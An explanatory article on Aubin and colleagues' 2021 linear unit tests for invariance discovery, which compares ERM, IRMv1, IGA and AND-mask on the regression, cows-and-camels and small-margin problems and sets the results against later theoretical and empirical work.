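# "Linear Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery" by Aubin, Słowik, Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz (2021)

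## What the paper tests and how

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposes six small problems for measuring out-of-distribution generalization, the ability of a predictor to perform well on data drawn under conditions that differ from those of its training. The name comes from software engineering, where a unit test is a quick check on one piece of a program. Here each test is an artificial dataset with a known right answer that a linear formula can produce. The six tests are plain and "scrambled" versions of three problems, one regression and two binary classifications. Aubin and colleagues tried inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), AND-mask and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which three of the paper's five authors had helped to invent. None of the three methods passed every test.

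The authors first gave the work as a spotlight talk on 11 December 2020, at a workshop on causality at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in February 2021. Carnegie Mellon University hosts the workshop's page, which lists the paper as number 32 and places Benjamin Aubin at CEA Saclay, Agnieszka Słowik at Cambridge, Martin Arjovsky at New York University, and Léon Bottou and David Lopez-Paz at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. The same list of spotlights includes *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a theoretical critique by Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, so IRM drew doubts from theory and from experiment on the same day. (Meta's website puts the Aubin and colleagues paper under 8 October 2021, which is probably just the date of the listing.)

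### Why some correlations should be stable

An environment is the set of conditions under which someone collected a dataset, such as a particular place, year or instrument. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the use of environments with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can do well in training by learning the colour of the ground, and then fail on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other, the difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable clue. Pooling the pictures removes that evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine-learning practitioners routinely pool data. Their example is MNIST, a popular version of the NIST handwriting data.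 The NIST data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST deliberately mixed the writers together.

Invariant features are inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. Spurious features also predict the target in training, but their relation to it can change or vanish in other environments.

Causality gives a reason to expect invariant features. If a mechanism produces the target $Y$ from its direct causes, and the differences between environments don't affect this mechanism, then the average value of $Y$ given its causes is the same in every environment, however much the causes themselves shift. The same isn't guaranteed for effects of $Y$, because the best way to predict $Y$ from an effect depends on how widely $Y$ varies and how noisy the effect is, and both can change. Arjovsky and colleagues count a change of conditions as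 valid if the causal graph stays free of loops, the expected value of $Y$ given its causes stays the same, and the noise in $Y$ stays within a finite range. They state that a predictor has the lowest worst-case error across all valid changes exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

Their smallest example has one cause and one effect. Writing $N(0, v)$ for Gaussian noise of variance $v$:

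$$X_1 = N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

The environments differ only in $s$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(s+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $s/(s+1)$. This is the usual rule for combining two noisy readings of one quantity, which weights each reading in inverse proportion to its noise variance. Here that variance is $s$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The weights therefore change with $s$, from 0.09 and 0.91 at $s = 10$ to 0.05 and 0.95 at $s = 20$. Regression on $X_2$ alone gives a weight of $s/(s+\tfrac{1}{2})$, which also changes with $s$, while regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 for every $s$.

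The stable predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has a larger training error. Arjovsky and colleagues do not list the errors, but they are easy to calculate. At $s = 10$, the mean squared error is 10 for this predictor and $s/(s+1)$, or 0.91, for the one that uses both inputs. Any procedure that minimizes only training error will therefore rely on $X_2$, and its predictor will do very well as long as nothing changes. But if someone fixes $X_2$ at one million, which the example allows, that predictor will be wrong by roughly 900,000.

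In this example, the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays constant, but the full distribution does not, because $s$ also sets the spread around the mean. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), who introduced IGA in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, use a stricter definition of invariance that requires the full distribution to stay constant. They therefore left out the two regression problems when they later ran the unit tests.

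### The methods

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training and serves as the baseline. If $R^e(f)$ is the average error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, ERM solves

$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f)$$

With environments of equal size, this is the same as pooling all the data.

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the inputs into features, and a final predictor $w$ that works on those features:

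$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The sum is the ERM objective again. The constraint allows only representations for which the same $w$ is the best final predictor in each environment separately. In the small example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies this with $w = 1$. If it also keeps $X_2$, the best $w$ at $s = 10$ is no longer the best at $s = 20$. A representation that discards all the inputs trivially satisfies the constraint too, but minimizing the sum rules it out.

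To solve this exactly one has to solve an optimization problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is now only a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The first term is the error in environment $e$. The gradient in the second term measures how fast that error changes when we scale all the predictions slightly up or down. If scaling in either direction would reduce the error, the predictor is not optimal in that environment, and the squared gradient adds a penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and at $\lambda = 0$ IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

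For squared error and a linear predictor, the penalty is zero when the predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, which gives only one equation per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues calculated that with $d$ inputs and $m$ environments, the zero-penalty predictors form a family with at least $d - m$ dimensions. The unit tests have ten inputs and three environments by default, so at least seven dimensions remain. The 2019 guarantee for linear problems therefore requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. Arjovsky and colleagues thought this requirement pessimistic, since two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Still, this requirement explains why the number of environments is one of the two settings that the unit tests vary, along with the number of spurious dimensions.

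IGA also penalizes gradients, but it takes them with respect to all the weights $\theta$ and compares them between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi add to the error the term

$$\lambda \cdot \mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla_\theta L_e(\theta)\big)\big)$$

where $L_e$ is the error in environment $e$. For each weight, one computes how much its gradient varies from environment to environment, and the trace adds these variances up. The idea is that a step that improves the predictor in one environment should improve it in the others. Agreement between gradients is not quite invariance, though. In a linear example that Koyama and Yamaguchi credit to a conversation with an author of the IRM paper, the right weights are 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect, and yet the gradients agree perfectly at 2 and 0. Their full objective deals with this by measuring the error after a gradient step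 from those weights, and a step of size one half lands on 1 and 0.

AND-mask changes the update rule and leaves the objective alone. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, motivate it with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. Someone has drawn red arrows over the solutions in one book and written the answers by hand in the other. A learner could get through both by reading the marks and never learn any chess. Averaging the gradients from the two books acts like a logical OR, because a push that comes from only one of them survives in the average. AND-mask still computes the average, but it sets to zero every component on whose sign too few environments agree. With $m$ environments, the component for weight $j$ survives only if

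$$\tau m \le \Big| \sum_e \mathrm{sign}\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big) \Big|$$

for a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. With three environments the sum of signs has size 1 or 3, barring exact zeros, so the threshold is in effect a switch. Up to one third every component passes and AND-mask is ERM; above that, only unanimous components pass. Three environments are also few for filtering out noise. Purely random signs agree across all three a quarter of the time, and across ten only once in 512.

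The last row in the comparison, the Oracle, is ERM trained on data whose spurious features have been shuffled so that they carry no information about the target. Its error is the best achievable, but building it requires knowing which features are spurious, information that no real learner has.

### The protocol

Each environment has 10,000 samples, and by default there are three training environments, five invariant dimensions and five spurious ones. Every method fits a linear predictor with about ten weights, so 30,000 training samples leave little room for ordinary overfitting. Aubin and colleagues drew 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, the values such as $\lambda$ or $\tau$ that training does not determine. They trained with 10,000 updates of Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

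Every update used the full batch of training data. IGA depends on this more than the other methods do. Koyama and Yamaguchi warn that with small batches, sampling noise in the gradients distorts the variance that IGA's penalty is meant to measure, and they report that they could not train a good invariant predictor that way.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022), which reuses the classification problems, restates the test procedure. One generates as many test environments as there were training environments, in the same way and with 10,000 samples each. One then shuffles the spurious features across the examples within each environment and averages the error over the environments. After the shuffle, every example keeps its own invariant features and target but has spurious features from another example. The spurious features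 therefore have the same set of values within each environment as before, but are no longer linked to the target.

Shuffling the spurious features does not change the output of a predictor that gives them zero weight, but it adds noise to the output of any other predictor. In the one-dimensional regression with $s = 10$, shuffling $X_2$ raises the error of the two-input predictor from 0.91 to about 35.6, while the error of the predictor that uses only $X_1$ stays at 10. Shuffling is a gentler test than some, because it raises the error only slightly if a predictor relies only slightly on spurious features. In Colored MNIST, an image problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019, the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test data, so colour is misleading rather than just uninformative.

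In the scrambled problems, marked with an "s" as in Example 2s, the authors multiply every input vector by one random orthonormal matrix, the same in all environments. This rotates the space, and may reflect it, without stretching it. The invariant predictor is still linear and has the same error as before, but no column of the data is purely invariant or purely spurious any more, so a method that works by selecting inputs has no suitable ones to keep. Images are more like the scrambled problems. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation presumably runs between the things in front of the camera and not between pixels, so a useful method has to find the right combinations of inputs by itself. They had already scrambled some of their synthetic data in 2019, and IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM there.

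The objectives of ERM, IRMv1 and IGA take the same values before and after a rotation, so in theory scrambling should not affect them (in practice Adam treats each weight separately, which may matter a little). Scrambling can affect AND-mask, which compares signs one weight at a time, because after the rotation the weights no longer correspond to invariant or spurious features.

Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features in the test data but not in the validation data, which they used to pick among the 20 hyperparameter settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which Lopez-Paz wrote with Ishaan Gulrajani, describes this kind of choice as selection on a "training-domain validation set". Selecting on data that follow the test distribution would instead use information that is not available in real use. But unshuffled validation data favour predictors that rely on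 the spurious features, and these predictors do badly on the test data. In the one-dimensional regression, the unstable predictor would have a validation error of 0.91 and the stable one an error of 10, so the search may have favoured settings that nearly switch off the invariance penalty.

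## The regression test and the small-margin test

Invariance methods can come close to the Oracle on two of the three problems. In Example 1, a regression problem, the default three environments are enough. In Example 3, a classification problem, the methods need about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

### Regression from causes and effects

Example 1 enlarges the small cause-and-effect regression described above to five causes and five effects. In environment $e$, Aubin and colleagues draw

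$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim N(0, \sigma_e^2), \quad \tilde y \sim N(W_{yx}\, x_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_e^2), \quad x_{\text{spu}} \sim N(W_{xy}\, \tilde y, 1), \quad y = \tfrac{2}{d}\, \mathbf{1}^\top \tilde y$$

Here $x_{\text{inv}}$, $\tilde y$ and $x_{\text{spu}}$ have five coordinates each, and all environments share the random Gaussian matrices $W_{yx}$ and $W_{xy}$. With $d = 10$ inputs, the target $y$ is the average of the coordinates of $\tilde y$. The paper gives $\sigma_e^2$ as 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the environments E0, E1 and E2. Because the noise changes between environments, methods that look for features with the same distribution in every environment cannot solve the problem. Nor can invariant causal prediction, an older method that needs the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment.

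The mean squared errors on the shuffled test data were:

| | E0 | E1 | E2 | E0, scrambled | E1, scrambled | E2, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 | 0.05 | 11.24 | 20.06 |
| AND-mask | 0.11 | 11.39 | 20.28 | 0.07 | 12.13 | 21.52 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 | 11.98 | 21.27 | 0.19 | 11.92 | 21.08 |
| ERM | 1.62 | 14.25 | 24.22 | 1.61 | 14.23 | 24.14 |
| IGA | 4.47 | 18.46 | 29.48 | 4.55 | 18.68 | 29.81 |

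The Oracle's errors are almost exactly 0.05, 11.25 and 20, which are five times the squares of 0.1, 1.5 and 2. Even with the right weights on the causes, a predictor can't predict the noise in the five coordinates of $\tilde y$, and that noise adds up to these variances if $y$ is the sum of the coordinates and 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations. The printed formula makes $y$ the average and treats the three numbers as variances, which would give errors of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) reran the test in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and got the same averages to the second decimal, so the mistake is probably in the formula and not in the table. Their rerun suggests another mistake, in the recipe for extra environments. With six environments, their Oracle had an average error of 22.21. The expected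 error is about 89 if the extra noise levels are uniform between 0.01 and 10, as described in the paper, but about 23 if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over that range.

ERM's errors suggest that the matrices used in the experiments also differed from the printed description. If the entries of both matrices were standard Gaussian, as printed, a pooled least-squares fit would rely so heavily on the effects that shuffling them would push its error in E2 well above 100. A rough calculation shows that the reported 24.22 fits entries about a fifth as large. If that is right, always predicting zero would give errors of about 0.06, 13.5 and 24, slightly better than ERM in every environment. The average gap between the Oracle and always predicting zero is then only about 2.1. IRMv1 closes about two thirds of this gap, and AND-mask closes about nine tenths of it on the unscrambled problem.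 Both methods therefore do learn the invariant relation, but coming close to the Oracle is less impressive here than the raw errors suggest.

Why are three environments enough for IRMv1? Everything in the problem scales with $\sigma_e$ except the unit noise in the effects. Written out for this problem, the condition for a zero penalty takes the form

$$\sigma_e^2\, Q(w) + \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 = 0$$

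where $w_{\text{spu}}$ holds the weights on the effects and $Q(w)$ is the same in every environment. If this holds for two different values of $\sigma_e$, both terms must be zero, so all the spurious weights are zero. Two environments therefore suffice, however many effects there are. (The general count of at least seven leftover dimensions assumes that the environments' conditions cut across one another, and here they only touch.) The experiments agree: when Aubin and colleagues added spurious dimensions and kept three environments, IRMv1 and AND-mask did not get worse on this problem. The remaining gap to the Oracle presumably comes from training with a finite penalty.

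AND-mask succeeds for a different reason. In E0 the effects are nearly all noise, so the best weights on them are close to zero. Once a spurious weight grows past its best value in E0, its gradient in E0 has the opposite sign from its gradients in E1 and E2, so AND-mask stops updating it. Scrambling weakens this mechanism, and AND-mask's average excess over the Oracle rises from 0.18 to 0.79, still far below ERM's 2.9.

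IGA does worse than ERM because its penalty favours the wrong predictor. The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with weights $a$ on the cause and $b$ on the effect, is enough to show it. Up to a factor of 2, the two gradients are

$$s(a + b - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(a + 2b - 2) + b$$

These stay constant as $s$ changes only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the gradients agree perfectly for a predictor that ignores the cause and copies the effect. This fits another of the paper's results, that IGA's performance collapsed with even one spurious feature.

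Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, tested how much IRM's success on this kind of regression depends on the size of the true weights. They used four versions of the problem, with or without a hidden common cause and with two noise patterns, and drew the entries of both weight matrices from a zero-centred Gaussian. IRM beat ERM in all four versions at a scale of 0.35 but lost in all four at 0.1. A general difficulty in learning small weights doesn't explain the reversal, since ERM trained by gradient descent still matched the exact least-squares solution.

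Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 finds poor solutions when the true weights are far from a vector of ones, because it holds its dummy classifier fixed at that vector. Their argument is shaky. They put the chance that a true weight falls between 0.5 and 1.5 at 70% for the larger scale, but for a Gaussian centred on zero that chance is never more than about 24%. The representation can also absorb any rescaling of the dummy, so the distance can matter only by affecting the course of training. Part of the reversal may have a simpler cause. Xiao and Madhyastha also shrank the link from the target to its effects, so at a scale of 0.1 the effects carry little information, ERM relies on them little, and IRM has less to correct. Whatever the cause, the result limits what a pass on Example 1 shows, because the weight scale that fits Aubin and colleagues' errors, about 0.2, lies between the scale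 at which IRM won and the one at which it lost.

### A small invariant margin

Example 3 is a linear version of a problem with two interleaved spirals from the AND-mask paper. A fair coin decides the label $y$, and both groups of features then depend on it:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim N(\pm\gamma,\, 0.1), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim N(\pm\mu^e,\, 0.1)$$

The sign is plus for $y = 0$ and minus for $y = 1$. Every coordinate of $\gamma$ is 0.1 in all environments, while each environment has its own $\mu^e$, drawn from a standard Gaussian. So the spurious features separate the two classes about ten times as widely as the invariant ones, but in a direction that changes between environments. The invariant features here are effects of the label, not causes. Aubin and colleagues note that the predictor they want is optimal in the worst case but not causal, so this test measures invariance alone.

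As in Example 1, the noise level of 0.1 could be a variance or a standard deviation. The best invariant predictor would misclassify 24% of the examples if it is a variance and 1.3% if it is a standard deviation. The Oracle's reported error is 0.00 in the original paper and 0.01 in two later reruns, so 0.1 must be a standard deviation.

With three environments, every method did badly. IRMv1 had an error of about 0.49, ERM 0.48 and IGA 0.47, against 0.50 for guessing. AND-mask reached about 0.35 on the unscrambled version, with a spread of 0.22 between repetitions, which suggests that it solved the problem completely in about 30% of the runs and was near chance in the rest. The signs of the gradients make this plausible. Early in training, the sign of the gradient on a spurious weight depends on the matching coordinate of $\mu^e$. Three random signs agree a quarter of the time, so the chance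 that AND-mask blocks all five spurious weights is $(3/4)^5$, or 24%.

IRMv1's failure has nothing to do with poor training. Take any linear predictor with weights $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$. In environment $e$, its scores for the two classes are centred on plus and minus

$$w_{\text{inv}} \cdot \gamma + w_{\text{spu}} \cdot \mu^e$$

and their spread around these centres is the same in every environment. The same scaling of the scores is therefore optimal everywhere if $w_{\text{spu}} \cdot \mu^e$ equals the same number $c$ in every environment. With three environments this gives three linear equations for five spurious weights, and they always have solutions (barring coincidences in the draws of $\mu^e$). So some combination of spurious features looks perfectly invariant in training. It also looks better than the real thing. For the best such combination, the class centres typically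 lie about nine standard deviations from the decision boundary, compared with 2.2 for the invariant features. A method that solved the IRM problem exactly would choose it.

With five environments there is still one solution for each $c$, though it is usually weaker, at about three standard deviations. With six environments there are six equations for five unknowns, and in general the only solution is $c = 0$ with all spurious weights at zero.

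*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this as a general theorem. Its data model has the same form as Example 3, but allows unequal classes, a different amount of spurious noise in each environment, and any invertible linear mixing of the features. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it concerns the objective itself. Let $E$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every nontrivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu^e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses $d_e + 1 - E$ spurious directions, and has lower training error than the best invariant predictor. The invariant predictor is therefore the optimum of the IRM problem exactly when $E > d_e$. For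 the dimensions of the unit tests, this means six environments, while the sufficient condition in the original IRM paper requires seven.

Below the threshold, IRM is not guaranteed to learn a mostly invariant predictor with just a little spurious information mixed in. A second theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant one in every environment where its margin, measured in standard deviations, is larger. In Example 3 with three environments, this holds for about 98% of random draws.

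Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten. On Example 3, IRMv1 and AND-mask performed nearly as well as the Oracle with about six environments, which Aubin and colleagues explain with the same count. The next table lists their averages for three environments beside the errors that Koyama and Yamaguchi obtained with the published code for five and ten environments.

| | 3, plain | 5, plain | 10, plain | 3, scrambled | 5, scrambled | 10, scrambled |
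|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AND-mask | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| IRMv1 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| ERM | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| IGA | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The threshold is less sharp in practice than in the theorem. With six environments, Ahuja and colleagues found an error of 0.14 for IRM and 0.33 for ERM, so IRM did clearly better than ERM but still much worse than the Oracle. A spurious combination that nearly satisfies all six equations has a small penalty, and a finite $\lambda$ may not exclude it.

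With ten environments, ERM almost solves the problem too, and IRM no longer has an advantage on the plain version. ERM can rely on any spurious combination that puts the classes on the correct sides in each environment, while IRM also needs the classes to be equally far apart across environments. Ignoring noise, a combination that meets ERM's weaker condition exists whenever all the $\mu^e$ lie on one side of some plane through the origin. For random directions in five dimensions, this happens with probability 97% for six environments and 50% for ten. IRM therefore helps most in a fairly narrow range, where there are too many environments for a spurious combination to meet IRM's condition but few enough that one is still likely to meet ERM's.

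AND-mask matched the Oracle on the plain version from five environments on (better than the sign count predicts, which is 72% of runs), but it stayed at chance on the scrambled version with any number of environments. Scrambling rotates the inputs, so all ten contain some of the spurious features, whose class means are about ten times as large as those of the invariant features. The signs of all ten gradients are therefore close to random. With ten environments, the signs almost never all agree, so AND-mask with a strict threshold updates almost nothing. Adding environments makes agreement even rarer, a problem IRMv1 does not have.

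When Aubin and colleagues kept the number of environments at three and added spurious dimensions, every method got worse on both versions of Example 3. The count predicts this too, since three environments can rule out at most two spurious dimensions.

### Finding the invariant directions directly

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the structure of Example 3 without any invariance penalty. The first version, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of one class in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only in the spurious directions. ISR-Mean uses principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, to find the directions in which the averages vary. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining directions, and rotating the inputs does not affect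 the result.

Subtracting the overall average from $E$ class averages leaves at most $E - 1$ independent differences. With three environments, ISR-Mean can therefore find only two of the five spurious directions, and the other three look exactly like invariant ones. Finding all five takes six environments. IRM needs the same number because its condition on $w_{\text{spu}}$ also requires it to be perpendicular to every difference between the $\mu^e$. Both methods use the same information, but ISR-Mean uses a routine matrix calculation and a convex fit, while IRM has to optimize a non-convex objective. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ISR matched the Oracle on Examples 3 and 3s once there were six environments, while IRM needed more.

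The second version, ISR-Cov, compares covariances. If the noise in the spurious features has variance $\sigma_1^2$ in one environment and $\sigma_2^2$ in another, and the matrix $B$ describes how the spurious features enter the inputs, the covariances of one class differ by

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, B B^\top$$

This matrix contains every spurious direction, so in theory two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions. But in Example 3 the noise is the same in every environment, so the matrix is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore built a variant, Example 3′, in which the standard deviation of the spurious noise varies between 0.1 and 0.3. ISR-Cov matched the Oracle on this variant with two or more environments, while the other methods did about as badly as on Example 3.

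Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They add structure to the data that lets their method work with far fewer environments, and prove that ERM and IRM still need a number of environments proportional to the number of spurious dimensions. The six-environment threshold in Example 3 is therefore partly a limit of methods that compare only class means. ISR avoids this limit by assuming that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. The user must also specify how many invariant directions to keep, which is known for a unit test but has to be guessed for real data.

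## The cows and camels test

Example 2 is the only one of the three problems in which the invariant features completely determine the target, so the right predictor makes no errors. The invariance methods helped least on this problem. With three environments, none of them did better than ERM on either version.

The problem imitates the photographs of cows and camels, with ten numbers in place of an image. In environment $e$, an example is a cow with probability $s^e$, and its background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) with probability $p^e$. Aubin and colleagues set $s^e$ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and $p^e$ to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in the three default environments. Extra environments draw $s^e$ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, and $p^e$ between 0.9 and 1. The features are

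$$x_{\text{inv}} = 0.01 \cdot (\pm \mathbf{1} + N(0, 0.1)), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = \pm \mathbf{1} + N(0, 0.1)$$

with a plus sign for cows and for grass. The label $y$ is 1 if the five animal features add up to more than zero. On either reading of the 0.1, as a variance or as a standard deviation, the noise is far too small to change the sign of this sum, so $y$ is 1 for practically every cow and 0 for every camel.

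### What the errors mean

A predictor that sees only the background is wrong in 5%, 3% and 1% of the training examples. Its error on the shuffled test data is much higher. In the first environment, 30% of the examples are cows, and the share with grass is

$$0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.32$$

After the shuffle, the predictor is wrong on cows that have received sand and on camels that have received grass:

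$$0.30 \times 0.68 + 0.70 \times 0.32 = 0.428$$

The same calculation gives 0.50 and 0.42 for the other two environments. Here are these values beside the reported errors:

| | E0 | E1 | E2 | E0, scrambled | E1, scrambled | E2, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (calculated) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IRMv1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IGA | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
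| AND-mask | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

IRMv1 and IGA evidently learned only the background. Their errors of 0.43 and 0.42 are below the 0.50 expected from guessing only because cows and grass are both rare in E0 and both common in E2. Always answering "camel" in E0 would give an error of only 0.30.

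Hyperparameter selection is less likely to be at fault here than in the regression test, where the unstable predictor did better on the unshuffled validation data. In this test, a predictor that relies on the animal misclassifies no validation examples, while one that relies on the background misclassifies about 3%. If any of the 20 settings had produced a predictor that relies on the animal, selection by classification error would have picked it.

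### The obstacle of scale

Aubin and colleagues point out that using the animal features alone requires large weights. If every background weight is 1, the animal weights must be above 100 to determine the prediction when animal and background disagree, because the animal features are 100 times smaller.

Plain gradient descent reaches such weights very slowly. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the size of its input, so the animal weights grow 100 times more slowly than the background weights. Each unit of growth also changes the prediction 100 times less, so the animal's influence grows about 10,000 times more slowly. Regularization that penalizes squared weights also discourages the right predictor, because the penalty on a weight of 100 is 10,000 times the penalty on a weight of 1.

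Adam's separate step sizes remove part of the handicap. Even so, at its usual step size of 0.001, 10,000 updates can move a weight by only about 10. (Invariant-feature subspace recovery came close to the Oracle on both versions, but Wang and colleagues give the animal features a scale of 0.02 in their appendix, which halves the required weights.)

IRMv1's penalty can make matters worse. Under log loss, the usual loss for classification, a predictor that is always right can still reduce its loss by scaling up its scores, so the gradient in the penalty is not zero at any finite weight. A background-only predictor is sometimes wrong, so it has a best finite scale, which is similar in the three environments. Ignoring the noise, a background-only predictor with scores of plus and minus 3.5 has an average penalty of about 0.003. An animal-only predictor has a higher penalty when its weights are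 between about 2 and 86. IRMv1 thus penalizes the right predictor more than the wrong one over most of the range of weights that training has to pass through.

Aubin and colleagues also warn that, with enough dimensions, a predictor may reach zero training error from the background alone, and a penalty based on training error would then accept it. This can't have happened with the default settings, because about 900 of the 30,000 training examples show an animal on the wrong background, and the five noisy background features don't reveal which ones.

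When Aubin and colleagues increased the number of environments, ERM outperformed IRMv1 and AND-mask on this problem, and IGA improved drastically on Example 2 but not on Example 2s. Scrambling doesn't change IGA's objective, so the difference presumably comes from the Adam optimizer. In the plain version, Adam can take larger steps relative to the gradient on the five animal weights, but after scrambling, no weight belongs to the animal alone. In the rerun by Ahuja and colleagues with six environments, ERM showed a similar gap, with an error of 0.37 on the plain version and 0.46 on the scrambled one. IRM had an error of 0.46 on both, which matches the average from the background-only calculation for six environments.

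### Many perfect predictors

Ahuja and colleagues give a deeper explanation, based on whether the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that once they are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label. This is true in Example 2 but not in Examples 1 and 3, where the spurious features contain information about the target that the invariant ones lack. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people resemble Example 2, since people label a photograph of a cow by looking at the cow. An exception would be a photograph so blurred that the person has to guess from the background.

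Their illustration has two binary inputs. $X_{\text{inv}}$ is a fair coin, the label $Y$ equals $X_{\text{inv}}$, and $X_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with $X_{\text{inv}}$ with a probability $p^e$ above one half that depends on the environment. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\left(X_{\text{inv}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + w_{\text{spu}}\left(X_{\text{spu}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge 0$$

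Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ is right on all four combinations of the inputs, so weights of 1 and 0.9 do as well as weights of 1 and 0. All these classifiers also satisfy IRM's constraint if one counts errors, because no final predictor can improve on zero errors in any environment. A new environment changes only how often each combination occurs ($p^e$), so even infinitely many environments rule out none of these classifiers. But if $X_{\text{spu}}$ takes the new value $-1$ while $X_{\text{inv}}$ is 1, the classifier with weights 1 and 0.9 gets the label wrong.

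In Example 3, by contrast, six environments were enough to exclude every spurious solution. With partial information, though, no number of environments is guaranteed to be enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) also studies two binary inputs, in a simplified version of Colored MNIST with noisy labels. It proves that IRM with a linear final predictor can miss the truly invariant predictor even with unlimited data from infinitely many environments.

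Ahuja and colleagues generalize their illustration. The label now depends on which side of a hyperplane the invariant features lie on, and it may be flipped at random at a rate $q$ that is the same everywhere. The observed inputs may be any invertible linear mixture of the features. Two theorems describe what can go wrong.

The impossibility theorem assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes. If invariant features in new environments can take any value, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of $q$ in all of them. Tilting the true hyperplane slightly within the gap changes no training labels, so the same data could have come from either hyperplane. The two hyperplanes give different labels somewhere outside the training data, and the data from a new environment may lie there. Linear regression avoids this problem because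 a slope learned in one region holds everywhere.

The insufficiency theorem therefore also assumes that new environments contain only invariant features already seen in training, and that the spurious features were bounded in training but can take new values later. ERM and IRM still fail under these assumptions. If the true classifier leaves a margin of $c$ and the spurious features have length at most $z$, adding spurious weights of length up to $c/(2z)$ keeps a margin of at least $c/2$. No training prediction changes, so both ERM and IRM accept the altered classifier, and a large enough spurious value in a new environment makes it fail.

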